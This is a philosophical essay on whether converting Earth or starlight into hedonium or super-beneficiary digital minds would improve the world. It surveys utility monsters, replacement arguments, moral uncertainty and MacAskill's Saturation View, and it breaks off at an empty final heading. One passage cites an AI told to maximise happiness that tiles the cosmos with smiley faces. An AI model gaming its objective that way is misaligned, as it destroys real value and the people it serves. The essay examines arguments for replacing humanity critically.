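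Making preferences very strong is harder, because it is unclear what strength means. In standard decision theory, a utility function u and the function 1000u + 5 describe the same agent, since both lead to the same choices. A preference is therefore strong only in relation to the agent's other preferences. We need a common scale to say that a machine wants something a thousand times more than a person does. Some methods of setting this scale give every agent's preferences equal influence. This mostly rules out super-beneficiaries of this kind, but it may also give a thermostat as much weight as a person.

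On objective list theories, digital minds could have more knowledge, deeper friendships and more elaborate achievements than we can, and might never do anything wrong. But if a good life needs a mixture of goods, a mind that never tires of one of them may have no reason to pursue the rest.

The last route is to change the size of minds. Suppose a mind that uses c units of energy has wellbeing cᵃ. A fixed supply of energy then yields total wellbeing in proportion to cᵃ⁻¹. The total is highest with a vast number of tiny minds if a is below 1, and with a few gigantic ones if a is above 1. Human-sized minds are best only if something special happens at our scale, which Shulman and Bostrom find a little suspicious. The gain from changing size could still be modest. With a = 0.9, making minds a million times smaller raises the total only fourfold.

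Shulman and Bostrom argue that their conclusion is robust because most popular theories of wellbeing allow at least one of the many routes to super-beneficiaries. This is a good reason to think super-beneficiaries are possible. It gives less support to any particular plan for converting a planet, because whoever converts it has to choose a design. A hedonist would consider a mind that repeats one intense pleasure forever close to ideal, while someone who values balance would consider it a poor use of matter. The chance that the chosen design is valuable is the chance that the theory behind it is right, which may be much lower than the chance that at least one theory on the list is right.

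### Whether anything would feel it

For a hedonist, the second factor is zero unless digital systems can have experiences. Pearce thinks they can't, at least not unified ones. But when Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and others in early 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median estimate was 90% that a computer system with subjective experience is possible in principle. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median estimate that a computer could have wellbeing without any experience was only 10%, so most of these experts would not expect a planet of unconscious computers to have wellbeing just because the computers had preferences.

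The 90% covers every kind of computer system, and respondents thought that simulated brains were the most likely to support experience. A designer of hedonium, however, would want to move away from brains. Shulman and Bostrom note that blind people are as conscious as anyone, so much of the visual cortex could presumably be left out. Each cut saves energy but takes the design further from the only systems we know to be conscious. Experts' confidence that a complete simulated brain could be conscious therefore doesn't carry over to a stripped-down one.

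Some researchers think that consciousness depends on a body and its surroundings. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts that this may be so, but argues that a simulation would then have to include the body and surroundings too. On this view, digital experience remains possible, but each mind would need more operations, so a star's energy could run fewer minds.

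### Whether two identical runs contain twice the experience

The most efficient way to produce pleasure from a planet's matter is to find the best program and run it over and over. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). If Unification is true, 10²⁵ identical blissful minds around a star contain no more pleasure than one of them.

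Bostrom defends Duplication mainly by arguing that Unification has unacceptable consequences, such as that copying a brain in agony adds no pain to the world. If the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere already, so under Unification nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure. Unification would also undermine science in such a universe. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 K, and somewhere a few unlucky observers misread it as 3.1 K. We trust our reading because nearly all observers get the correct one, but Unification allows only one experience of each kind, which makes the mistaken readings as common as the correct ones. Bostrom found only one philosopher, Arnold Zuboff, who had explicitly defended Unification, as part of an argument that all conscious life is a single person.

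Bostrom imagines duplicating an experience by sliding a thin insulator lengthwise through every wire and component of a computer that runs a conscious program. The two halves can then work independently, so there are two computers and two experiences without any added power. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists this "slicing problem" among the challenges to the view that computation is enough for consciousness. A maximiser could use slicing to get more pleasure from the same power, but only until the machine reached Landauer's limit, because each half still has to erase its own bits. In an early draft, Bostrom adds that a computer with unreliable parts might produce a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85 of one.

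Counting digital minds is already difficult on present-day hardware. The chips that run large language models often interweave the computations for many conversations. Shiller (2025) argues in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* that even if each computation would be conscious when run alone, it is unclear how to interpret them when they are mixed.

Bostrom's case for Duplication is convincing about experiences, but it doesn't carry over to every theory of wellbeing. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, argue that if wellbeing consists in an agent's goals and commitments, identical copies have the same interests, and the amount at stake does not grow in proportion to their number. Only if wellbeing depends on experience might each copy count separately. A preference utilitarian who agrees with them has much less reason to fill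 a planet with copies, whatever the energy budget. (Whether a second identical pleasure is worth as much as the first is a further question, about value and not about counting.)

### Whether suffering costs the same as pleasure

In his 2012 essay, Shulman expected by default that the best possible hardware could produce as many units of pain per joule as units of pleasure, "by symmetry". The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has said what the units are. He compares this to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which has no answer until someone defines a unit of each. One proposal is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure or pain that a subject can detect. But it might seem like cheating to build a machine that packs in as many of these differences as possible without feeling anything very strongly.

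Knutsson also points out that the comparison leaves out what it takes to invent and build the hardware, and machines that suffer might be easier to make. The Center for Reducing Suffering questions the symmetry between pleasure and suffering, noting that on some Epicurean views, pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. Hedonium could then produce nothing better than perfect contentment, while suffering could still get very bad.

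These doubts leave Shulman's equality unsupported, but conversion is risky even if pain and pleasure take only roughly equal resources to produce, because a design mistake or a hostile owner could then turn an enormous gain into an enormous loss. Shulman and Bostrom themselves want any widely acceptable policy to include measures against the ultra-efficient production of suffering.

Caviola and Saad asked their experts to forecast the overall welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one appears. The median forecast was 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. A fifth of those who answered expected overall welfare to be negative. The optimists thought developers would design for happiness or that happier systems would sell better. The pessimists expected mistreatment, dull work and painful training. The median respondent also expected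 humans to have created only 37% of these minds on purpose, so most would have no designer aiming at their happiness.

The survey also covered super-beneficiaries, defined as digital minds with more than a thousand times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimate was that they would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare after ten years, and the most common answer was zero. Some respondents doubted that anyone would have a commercial reason to build them, that welfare keeps pace with computing power, or that "a thousand times a human's welfare" means anything. Others thought that even a few such beings could dominate the total. Ten years is very short compared with the time needed to dismantle a planet, so the low median is weak evidence about what is ultimately possible. It does suggest that creating digital minds would not automatically produce super-beneficiaries.

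### The case for hedonium as a goal

Most people dislike the idea of a universe full of identical bliss. A defender of hedonium can reply that this reaction comes from habit. In ordinary life, variety, company and success usually bring happiness, so we learn to treat them as valuable in themselves. When we imagine an unchanging experience, such as staring at a blank wall forever, we imagine being bored. But a mind in perfect bliss would not be bored, and if we could feel what it feels, we might prefer its life to our own.

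The defender then tries to show that only the total of good experience matters. The defender assumes that some difference between two worlds must explain any preference for one over the other, and that a full list of the experiences in a world describes everything about it that could matter. The defender concludes that a world's value is the sum of the values of the experiences on its list, and that hedonium produces the largest sum.

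The point about boredom is a good reason to be less confident in our first reaction, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. The argument also needs the premise that experiences contribute to value separately, which people who value variety or friendship deny. Someone who cares about variety can point out that a list of a thousand different experiences differs from a list of one experience repeated a thousand times. Similarly, the letters of a novel, in order, fully specify its text, but the merit of the novel is not the sum of the merits of its letters.

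The argument also depends on what "good experience" means. If it means whatever would make us prefer to live through a moment again, then more of it is preferable almost by definition, but an engineer would not know what to build. If it means a particular kind of pleasure that a machine could produce, the engineer would know what to build, but we would need a separate reason to think that this pleasure is all we want. A parent who wants her children to be safe, for example, would not accept a pleasant false belief that they are.

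### When the specification is wrong

Even people who agree about what has value could fail to describe it correctly to a machine. Baum and Owe's *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022) gives the example of an artificial intelligence that is told to maximise happiness and converts the accessible cosmos into smiley faces. The result might have no value, which would be a catastrophic loss compared with a cosmos that at least contains life on Earth.

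Smiles are a fairly good sign of happiness in people, but not when a machine produces them with as little energy as possible, because a drawing of a smiling face takes far less energy than a happy person. Any incomplete measure can fail in this way, since an efficient machine will not spend resources on what the measure leaves out. A better theory of consciousness would reduce this danger but not remove it. Bostrom and Shulman observe that many existing theories, taken literally, count extremely simple systems as slightly conscious. A machine that relied on such a theory might build trillions of these systems because each needs few resources. The value of its output would then depend entirely on the theory being right about the cases where it is hardest to believe.

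### A millionfold gain with a small chance of being worth anything

Suppose an inhabited region now produces one unit of wellbeing, and converting it would produce a million units if the theory behind the conversion is correct and nothing if it isn't. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that digital systems can be conscious, a 20% chance that pleasure is the right output if they can, and a 10% chance that the builders get the design right if both of those hold. The chance of success is then 1%, and the expected yield is 10,000 units. Conversion has a higher expected yield than leaving the region alone as long as the chance of success is above one in a million, so showing that hedonium is probably worthless isn't enough to answer the argument.

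The same arithmetic looks different once it includes the chance of producing suffering with equal efficiency.

| Chance of a million units of pleasure | Chance of a million units of suffering | Expected yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1.1% | −1,000 |
| 1 in 2 million | 0 | 0.5 |

Nobody can estimate either chance precisely enough to tell whether the second or third row applies. Increasing the gain doesn't help, because it multiplies both outcomes. With a gain of a billion, the result in the third row becomes minus a million.

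A small chance of a huge gain also does not settle which plan to choose. Someone else might propose filling the region with easily satisfied desires and claim a billionfold gain at the same odds. The same matter cannot be used for both plans, and the one with the larger claimed gain would be chosen even if its estimate were larger only because it was less careful. Comparing the two gains also requires a way to convert units of pleasure into units of satisfied desire, which none of the theories supplies.

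In the starlight case, the light currently produces no wellbeing. Leaving aside the resources needed to build the collectors, converting it is therefore worthwhile if the result is more likely to be pleasure than equally efficient suffering. Converting the Earth must also make up for the wellbeing that the planet already produces.

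## Testing whether more output makes a better world

Even if engineers build conscious machines that produce far more real wellbeing per joule than people do, the efficiency argument still depends on premise 3, that more of the output is always better. The best-known test of that premise is Nozick's utility monster of 1974, a being so efficient at turning resources into wellbeing that the total is highest when it gets everything and humanity gets nothing. Nozick thought the mere possibility of such a creature counted against utilitarianism, since hardly anyone believes that people ought to sacrifice themselves to it.

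Baum and Owe ask whether people should replace humanity with something superior in every morally relevant respect if all humans would die as a result. They call this the Difficult Question, and it is harder than the case of a monster, which is easy to dislike. One intuition in favour is that we should make something better if we can, and that merely being human gives nobody extra moral weight. Against this, humanity seems good despite its flaws, and it seems unfair to ask people to bring about the deaths of everyone they love. Baum and Owe think the difficulty has little to do with humans in particular, since someone who values all life on Earth would be just as troubled by a plan to replace all of it.

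The replacements in this question are better than us in every way, but replacing us could still be wrong, because the deaths that made room for them might count heavily against the plan.

### Replacing people one at a time

In *Group prioritarianism* (2024), the philosopher Frank Hong argues that almost every theory that judges worlds by wellbeing alone favours a world without humans. He assumes that the resources one happy human needs could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times the human's wellbeing. This assumption is modest compared with Bostrom's figures, which imply several hundred billion extra minds for each person now on Earth.

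Suppose 100 happy humans use all the available resources, and one is replaced with ten super-beneficiaries. If that improves the world, so does the next replacement, and after 100 replacements there are 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. "Better than" is normally transitive, meaning that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A. So the last world is better than all the others. Anyone who thinks the best world would include some humans has to deny that every replacement is an improvement.

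Giving each human a wellbeing of 1 and each super-beneficiary 100 shows how hard that is.

| View | Value of a population | 100 humans | After one exchange | 1,000 super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Sum of wellbeing | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average | Wellbeing per individual | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| Prioritarian | Sum of the square roots of wellbeing | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |
| Critical-level | Sum of wellbeing above or below 0.5 | 50 | 1,044.5 | 99,500 |

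Each exchange raises the total by 999. It also raises the average, because the newcomers are much better off than the person they replace.

Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for those who are worse off, but this doesn't necessarily lead them to side with humans. If the weighting is a square root, a hundred times the wellbeing counts only ten times as much. But the weighting applies to each individual separately, so the first benefits to each new mind get the most weight. Hong points out that the exchange would be an improvement even under a theory that ignored all wellbeing above the best human level, since ten lives at that level are worth more than one.

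On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some fixed level c. Each exchange then adds 999 − 9c, which is positive as long as c is below 111. If c is above 111, the exchange makes the world worse, but so does every life in it, since even the super-beneficiaries have a wellbeing of only 100, and the best population would be zero. A penalty for inequality doesn't count against the last world, because everyone in it is equally well off.

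Hong doesn't want humanity replaced. He assumes that sacrificing everyone to a utility monster would be wrong, and looks for a theory that explains why while still counting only wellbeing. He proposes giving additions to a group's total wellbeing less weight as that total grows, so that humans keep a share of the resources however efficiently other groups turn them into wellbeing.

His argument compares populations without regard to how they came about, which limits its use in the Earth case. Its result is the same whether somebody killed the 100 humans or they lived out their lives and had no children. It therefore doesn't support premise 5, that agents ought to bring about the best outcome.

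### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Views built on this idea are called person-affecting. They seem to offer a natural defence against replacing existing people with super-beneficiaries, since super-beneficiaries who never exist don't miss out on anything.

Hong distinguishes a strong and a weak view of what makes one world better than another. On the strong view, a world is better only if it is better for some particular person. On the weak view, being better for someone is one important consideration among several, and a world can be better overall without it. The reason for preferring the weak view comes from a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit. If we conserve natural resources, people now alive and people who come later all have a wellbeing of 100. If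 we exploit the resources, people now alive get 110, but the people who come later are different individuals and get only 50. Exploiting seems worse, but it is worse for nobody, because those with 50 have lives worth living and would otherwise not exist.

A weak view can imply that conservation is better in this case because it brings a higher total or a higher average. But replacing humans with super-beneficiaries also raises both. A weak view that gives these enough weight to imply that exploitation is wrong may therefore also imply that replacement is better.

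A strong view blocks Hong's exchanges because none of them makes anybody better off. But on this view, the worlds before and after an exchange can't be equally good. If they were, and one of the new minds then became a hundred times happier, the improved world would be better than the world before the exchange, even though nobody is better off in it than they were in the original. The strong view rules that out, so the worlds before and after the exchange must be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Hong concludes that the same is true of any two worlds with different populations. A future of very happy people would then be no better than a future of different people whose lives were barely worth living. He mentions a related view, developed by Ralf Bader, on which only populations of the same size are comparable. On that view, making everyone better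 off and adding one happy person would not be an improvement.

Incomparability removes a reason to replace humanity but doesn't supply a reason to keep it. The strong view does supply one when the people already exist. Converting the Earth would cut their lives short, which is worse for them, and it would not be better for anyone who would have lived without the conversion. A defender of the strong view can therefore say that killing the present population makes the world worse, but can't make the same objection to a plan to wait until the last generation has died and then fill the planet with super-beneficiaries.

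Person-affecting views can still support the case for capturing starlight. Bostrom considered a utilitarian who cares mainly about people who exist now, and concluded that she might want to settle space quickly so that some of them would live to enjoy it. Unlike a total utilitarian, she would have to weigh speed against safety. Her position also depends on how much vast resources could benefit a single person. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But Bostrom thought future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers without sharply diminishing returns. This possibility gives her a reason to capture starlight for people, but not to use those people as raw material.

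### How utilitarians reply

In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described an objection to total utilitarianism called the replacement argument. According to this argument, a utilitarian can't object to painlessly killing everyone if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, remarks that philosophers have hardly mentioned it since. But they keep repeating a similar objection to negative utilitarianism, that it would require anyone who could destroy the world to do so. Knutsson argues that people who reject negative utilitarianism on these grounds have at least as much reason to reject traditional utilitarianism.

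One of his cases, Suboptimal Earth, closely resembles the Earth case. In it, someone can raise the sum of wellbeing by killing every sentient being on Earth and replacing them with engineered animals, brains in vats or sentient machines. In another, Suboptimal Paradise, the world already contains no suffering. The gain in both cases may be tiny, so the theory held by advocates of conversion would justify replacement even without the enormous factors they cite. The replacement could also increase suffering, as long as it increased happiness by more.

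One reply is that being replaced would not be so terrible. The utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö writes warmly of giving way to wiser and happier successors, and pictures a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind, but answers that a negative utilitarian could describe just as vividly the torture that would never happen if everyone died now. He adds that killing seems easiest to justify when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, and that creating new happy beings does not seem a good enough reason to kill. Most people would probably agree with that, whatever they think of negative utilitarianism.

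A more practical reply is that killing everyone would never be the best available option. Other people would resist, and a machine built to carry out the plan might fail and create suffering instead. Knutsson also considers the argument that in a very large universe, many agents may face similar decisions, so someone who decides to kill for the sake of her values should expect more of the others to do things she would hate. He grants that a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI is plausibly best for a traditional utilitarian. The physical estimates support this reply, since the Earth might add only 0.06% to the output of a civilisation that has already used the other planets. But if the gain were large enough or the risk small enough, the theory would still imply that killing everyone was right.

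Some utilitarians, following R. M. Hare, say that people get the best results by sticking to firm moral rules rather than calculating in each case. Someone brought up that way wouldn't kill everyone even if doing so would produce the best outcome. Knutsson points out that this doesn't change the utilitarian test of whether an act is right. The best dispositions may also differ from person to person, and for a president or dictator with the power to replace humanity, they might include being ready to do it.

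### How fast value grows with resources

Someone who finds these results unacceptable might conclude that value doesn't simply add up. Bostrom's answer was that his case survives as long as some significant component of the good does. A simple formula shows what this involves. Let R be the resources a civilisation uses, with 1 for the present amount, and let the value they produce be

V(R) = 1000 ln(1 + R) + R.

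The first term is concave, so each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before. It might represent a good such as scientific discovery, if the important discoveries come first. The second term is linear, so every unit adds the same amount.

At R = 1, the concave term is 693 and the linear term is 1, so the concave good supplies 99.9% of the value and the linear good is easy to overlook. The two terms are equal when R is about 9,100. At R = 10⁶, the concave term is 13,816 and the linear term is a million, so the concave good's share is about 1.4%. Bostrom is therefore right about the arithmetic, since a component that now makes up about a seven-hundredth of all value could later account for almost all of it.

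The word "significant" in his claim still matters, because resources are limited. If the linear term were R divided by a billion, it would not overtake the concave one until R reached about 3 × 10¹³. Capturing all the Sun's light would provide only about 2 × 10⁹ times as much as reaches the Earth. A very small linear component might therefore never matter within one solar system.

The formula also rests on the assumption that only resources matter. Both terms rise with R, so the formula shows no loss from using more, even though converting the Earth would destroy something. To see how large a loss would cancel the gain, suppose that a civilisation has reached R = 10⁶ and that dismantling the Earth would have the same effect as raising R by 0.06%. The gain depends on the shape of the function. The bounded function in the last row never exceeds 1,000, however large R becomes.

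| Shape | Formula | Value at R = 1 | Value at R = 10⁶ | Gain from the Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R | 1 | 1,000,000 | 600 |
| Concave | 1000 ln(1 + R) | 693 | 13,816 | 0.6 |
| Bounded | 1000R/(R + 1) | 500 | Just under 1,000 | 0.0000006 |

Using more starlight is worthwhile under all three assumptions about value. It multiplies total value by a million, 20 or 2, depending on the assumption. But converting the Earth is a mistake under concave value if the resulting loss is worth more than 0.6, and under bounded value if there is almost any loss.

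If value is linear, the answer depends on the civilisation's size. At R = 10⁶, the 600 units gained from the Earth are less than a twentieth of the concave good in Bostrom's mixture. At R = 10⁹, the same 0.06% is 600,000 units, almost thirty times the concave good. Someone who thinks that even part of the good is linear therefore can't rely on the small percentage alone as a reason to spare the Earth. They need to hold that the Earth's value is also very large, or that there are limits on what one may do to increase value.

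### Bounded value in a crowded universe

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, found a complication for the idea that a ceiling on value settles whether more output makes a better world. They study theories, such as the average view, on which a world's value isn't a sum of separate contributions from the individuals in it. On such theories, the ranking of two options can depend on beings whom neither option affects.

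Suppose that ten billion people have a wellbeing of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or add new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. If nobody else exists, the average view favours the first option however many people the second adds, because the second can never bring the average above 1.5. Now suppose that the second option adds forty billion people, and that a background population with an average wellbeing of 1 will exist either way. By Tarsney and Thomas's formula, the average view favours adding the new people if the background population exceeds thirty billion.

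They prove that as the background population grows, the average view comes to agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average wellbeing. The same happens to "variable value" views, on which extra lives add less and less value and the value of numbers has an upper limit. This happens because a small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. When the beings we can affect are a tiny part of the whole, affecting twice as many of them makes about twice as much difference, even though the curve eventually flattens out.

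So a person can reject simple addition and still favour conversion, provided that the new minds are better off than the background average. Whether this happens depends on the size of the background population, which includes everyone who has already lived, other animals and any aliens. Tarsney and Thomas argue that it is at least much larger than the present human population, but Bostrom's figures allow a far larger number of minds, 10²⁵, around one star. Quintillions of insects and other animals are alive at any time, and over hundreds of millions of years they might outnumber those minds. If insects have no wellbeing, the background would probably have to include life on many other planets to be that large.

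A ceiling on value protects the Earth better if it applies only to what converted matter can produce. Someone might think that no quantity of machine pleasure is worth more than a certain amount, and that people and the living world have a separate kind of value. More pleasure elsewhere in the universe would then weaken the case for conversion, because new machines could add less value.

### Giving moral theories comparable weight

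Nobody knows which of these theories is right, so a way to act without settling the matter would be useful. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord examine the proposal that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and choose the option with the highest expected value. The probability assigned to each theory is our credence in it, or how likely we think it is to be true.

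They find that when enough lives are at stake, the total view tends to determine what we should do, even if we think it very unlikely. In one of their cases, a policy slightly benefits people now alive but risks extinction. As the possible future population grows, the loss according to the total view grows without limit, while the gain according to the rival theories they consider stays bounded. If that population is large enough, a 1% credence in the total view is enough to decide against the policy. Bostrom's claim about components uses the same arithmetic, but with a small linear part of the good in place of a small credence in a linear theory.

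The method needs a common scale, and the theories don't supply one. Greaves and Ord compare a group of four people, each with a wellbeing of 50, to a group of sixteen, each with 25. Moving from the smaller group to the larger lowers the average by 25 and raises the total by 200. If we have equal credence in the average and total views, the expected change is (200 − 25)/2 = 87.5, which favors the larger group. But we could just as well measure the average in units a million times smaller, which turns the loss of 25 into a loss of 25 million and reverses the result.

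One way to set the scale is range normalisation, which gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Suppose we are divided between a linear theory and a preservation theory, on which only the Earth's survival matters. We have three options, and converting the Earth would add 0.06% to the yield.

| Option | Linear theory | Preservation theory | Combined, with equal credence |
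|---|---|---|---|
| Convert nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Convert everything except the Earth | 0.9994 | 1 | 0.9997 |
| Convert everything | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the linear theory, leaving the Earth alone loses almost no value, whereas under the preservation theory, converting it loses all of it. Converting the Earth is therefore the better choice only if our credence in the linear theory is above 99.94%. Even on the estimate most favourable to conversion, where the Earth adds 19%, that credence would have to be above 86%. Making the whole project a billion times larger changes neither threshold, because the normalisation removes the advantage of size.

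Greaves and Ord mention a serious problem with this method, that its result can depend on which options we list. If we leave out the middle option, converting everything wins once our credence in the linear theory passes 50%. We could avoid this by normalising over all possible options, but those are hard to specify precisely, and a theory with no upper limit on value may have no best option. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord have argued for equalising the spread of each theory's values, measured by variance, partly because that method doesn't need a best and a worst option.

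Strong person-affecting views do not fit easily into any of these schemes. Greaves and Ord set aside theories that leave some options incomparable, because it is unclear what number to give an option that is neither better nor worse than another, nor equally good. Someone who rejects Hong's exchanges because of a person-affecting view therefore still has no agreed way to weigh that view against the total view.

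## Testing whether copies count as much as variety

On the total, average, prioritarian and critical-level views, a world's value depends on how much wellbeing each individual in it has, not on whether the individuals are alike. If one design of mind turns energy into wellbeing better than any other, the best use of a fixed supply of energy is to run as many copies of that design as possible. The result is a future made almost entirely of copies of one kind of life or experience. William MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem in *The Saturation View*, an April 2026 draft from Forethought that grew out of his work with Christian Tarsney. He observes that no society has yet had to choose between variety and wellbeing, because institutions that enforced uniformity usually made people worse off. Societies could face that choice with digital minds, because their makers could search for the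 happiest design and copy it exactly.

### Why identical lives come out best

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same large number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and hardly any two people are alike in body, personality, interests or achievements. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He finds Variety clearly better, but two principles that nearly all theories of population ethics accept imply that Homogeneity is better.

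- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same individuals, and some are better off in one of them while nobody is worse off, that world is better.
- Anonymity: if two worlds contain the same number of individuals at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good.

Suppose that Variety contains three people, with wellbeing of 8, 9 and 10.

1. Raise the first two people to 10 without changing what kind of people they are. Two people gain and nobody loses, so by Pareto the new world is better than Variety.
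2. The new world has three people at 10, and so does Homogeneity. By Anonymity, they are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

The same steps work for any number of people. Anonymity is the natural assumption to reject, because it implies that only levels of wellbeing matter in a population. But anyone who rejects it needs another account of what makes one population better than another.

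### Reasons for valuing variety

Variety is often useful. It helps people explore and learn, and someone who is unsure what has value may want to hedge by producing many different things. MacAskill argues that Variety is better even after we account for these benefits.

MacAskill asks us to imagine a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything people have felt so far, but very slightly less good than another moment that would take the same resources. A maximiser would repeat the better moment almost endlessly, and the other would never happen. This seems to him a tremendous loss. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Saturation View some responses* makes the fair criticism that the sense of loss could still come from the usefulness of new experiences, since nothing in the example rules that out.

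MacAskill also argues that most of us, if offered an extraordinarily long life, would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if we were guaranteed never to get bored. Utilitarians tend to deny that the boundaries between people matter much in themselves, so if variety is good within a life, they have some reason to think it is good across lives. The same LessWrong commenter doesn't share the preference for variety within a life, and would pick an amazing experience over a slightly lesser one every time, given no memory of having had either.

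An earlier forum post, *Population ethics and the value of variety*, applies this amnesia test to several goods. Eating the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, seems about twice as good as eating it once. Watching a great film twice that way seems less clearly so, and the case of a musician who forgets a song and then writes it again is close to horrifying. If these reactions are right, discoveries and creations lose value when repeated but simple pleasures don't, which is a problem for an argument against hedonium, since hedonium consists only of pleasure.

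Another of MacAskill's arguments starts from cases where we care more that something exists or has been done at all than how many times. The first *David* was worth more than any of its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. Perhaps the same is true of lives and experiences. But a second happy person can enjoy existing, which a replica of a statue can't. In a comment on the amnesia post, a reader imagines that we can rescue either eleven identical people or ten different ones. The eleven would say that there is one more of them, and it is hard to see why their resemblance should count against them.

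MacAskill's remaining argument is that valuing variety makes possible a theory that avoids several notorious problems at once.

### How the Saturation View works

The Saturation View can take whole lives or single experiences as its basic units, and MacAskill leans towards experiences. Every experience belongs to a type, which depends on features like its emotional quality, its complexity and what it represents, but not on how good it is. The types form a landscape in which more similar types lie closer together.

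An experience adds intensity, in proportion to its wellbeing, at its own point in the landscape and at nearby points. The value at each point is a concave function φ of the intensity there, so each addition counts for less than the one before, and φ approaches a ceiling without ever reaching it. Leaving suffering aside, the value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I(s)) dμ(s),

where I(s) is the intensity at point s, C(s) is the most value available there, and μ measures the size of each region. MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel lit by many small lamps. Copies of one experience brighten a single patch, which can get only so bright, and the rest of the wheel stays dark.

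The toy model in Forethought's draft replaces the landscape with a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells stand for types of experience that can be very good, and the central cell stands for experiences that are barely good. The wellbeing of an outer type spreads equally over its own cell and every neighbouring cell, including diagonals. The saturation function is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), and the value of the world is the sum over the nine cells.

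Suppose there are 18 units of wellbeing, all of the top-middle type. That type reaches all six cells in the top and middle rows, so each cell gets an intensity of 3 and a value of 3/4. Now suppose half of the wellbeing is of the bottom-middle type instead. Each type contributes 9/6 = 1.5 to every cell it reaches, and both reach the middle row.

| Row (three cells each) | Intensity per cell, one type | Value per cell | Intensity per cell, two types | Value per cell |
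|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Sum over all nine cells | 18 | 4.5 | 18 | 5.85 |

The same amount of wellbeing is worth 30% more when divided between two dissimilar types. Reaching a value of 5.85 with the top-middle type alone would take 234 units of wellbeing, thirteen times as much.

No cell can be worth more than 1, so the value of a monoculture stays below 6 however large it grows, while a varied world can approach 9. Twenty units divided equally between the two types are worth 6.06, more than any quantity of one type. The number of types matters less than how much of the grid they cover. Spreading the 18 units evenly over all eight outer types gives 5.83, slightly less than the two opposite types give, because on such a small grid the extra types mostly cover the same cells. For the full theory, MacAskill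 suggests that each type should reach only a tiny part of the landscape, so that approaching the maximum would take trillions of trillions of different forms.

On the Saturation View, an exact copy and a nearly exact one both add almost as much value as the original, and both add gradually less as their region fills up. If instead two identical runs of a program counted as one experience, which Bostrom called Unification, the second would add nothing, but changing the colour of one background object would restore its full value.

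### What the ceiling achieves

The toy model also shows how the view avoids the total view's implication that, for any population with excellent lives, some vast population with lives barely worth living is better. Derek Parfit called this implication the Repugnant Conclusion. In the toy model, barely good experiences can light only the central cell, so any number of them is worth less than 1. A ceiling on value also limits gambling. If the best possible world is worth 9, a one-in-a-million chance of it can never be better than a guaranteed 4.5, whereas on the total view a large enough prize would justify the gamble.

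A logarithm, which has no upper limit, would also reward variety, as one reader of Forethought's newsletter summary, *The Saturation View*, pointed out. But enough copies could then always make up for missing variety, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return. A commenter on the EA Forum version thinks it returns under the saturation view anyway. If there is no limit to how complicated a mind can be, a vast population could have lives full of great joys and great miseries that almost cancel out, with every experience unique. The draft's answer to part of this is that the size of the region covered matters, not the number of types in it. MacAskill accepts that the view can favour such a population, but doesn't find that repugnant.

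MacAskill's argument relies heavily on confining barely good experiences to a small region, an assumption he chooses partly because it gives the right answers. He treats the map of types as a mathematical structure built to fit our considered judgements, and leaves open whether any independent notion of similarity lies behind it. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises this from the tradition of John Stuart Mill, who thought that people find out which lives are good through "experiments in living". On that account, variety matters because it lets people discover what is worth wanting, and nobody can draw the map beforehand. The criticism is persuasive about the map's details, but less so about the comparison of Variety with Homogeneity, which we can make without a map.

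The most important unknown in judging a proposal to convert a planet is how many copies it takes to fill a region. MacAskill thinks value should rise almost linearly until the number of near-duplicates is large. As an illustration, he supposes that it takes 10³⁶ copies to reach half the maximum value. Bostrom's figures allow 10²⁵ minds around a star. If they all repeated the same experience once a second, they would need more than 3,000 years to reach that halfway point, and until then a solar system full of copies would be worth nearly as much as the total view implies. In the newsletter summary, copies lose value once there are millions of them, and the same minds would pass that number in the first second. These two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions about filling a solar system with hedonium, and the general case for variety is not enough to choose between them.

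### Objections and replies

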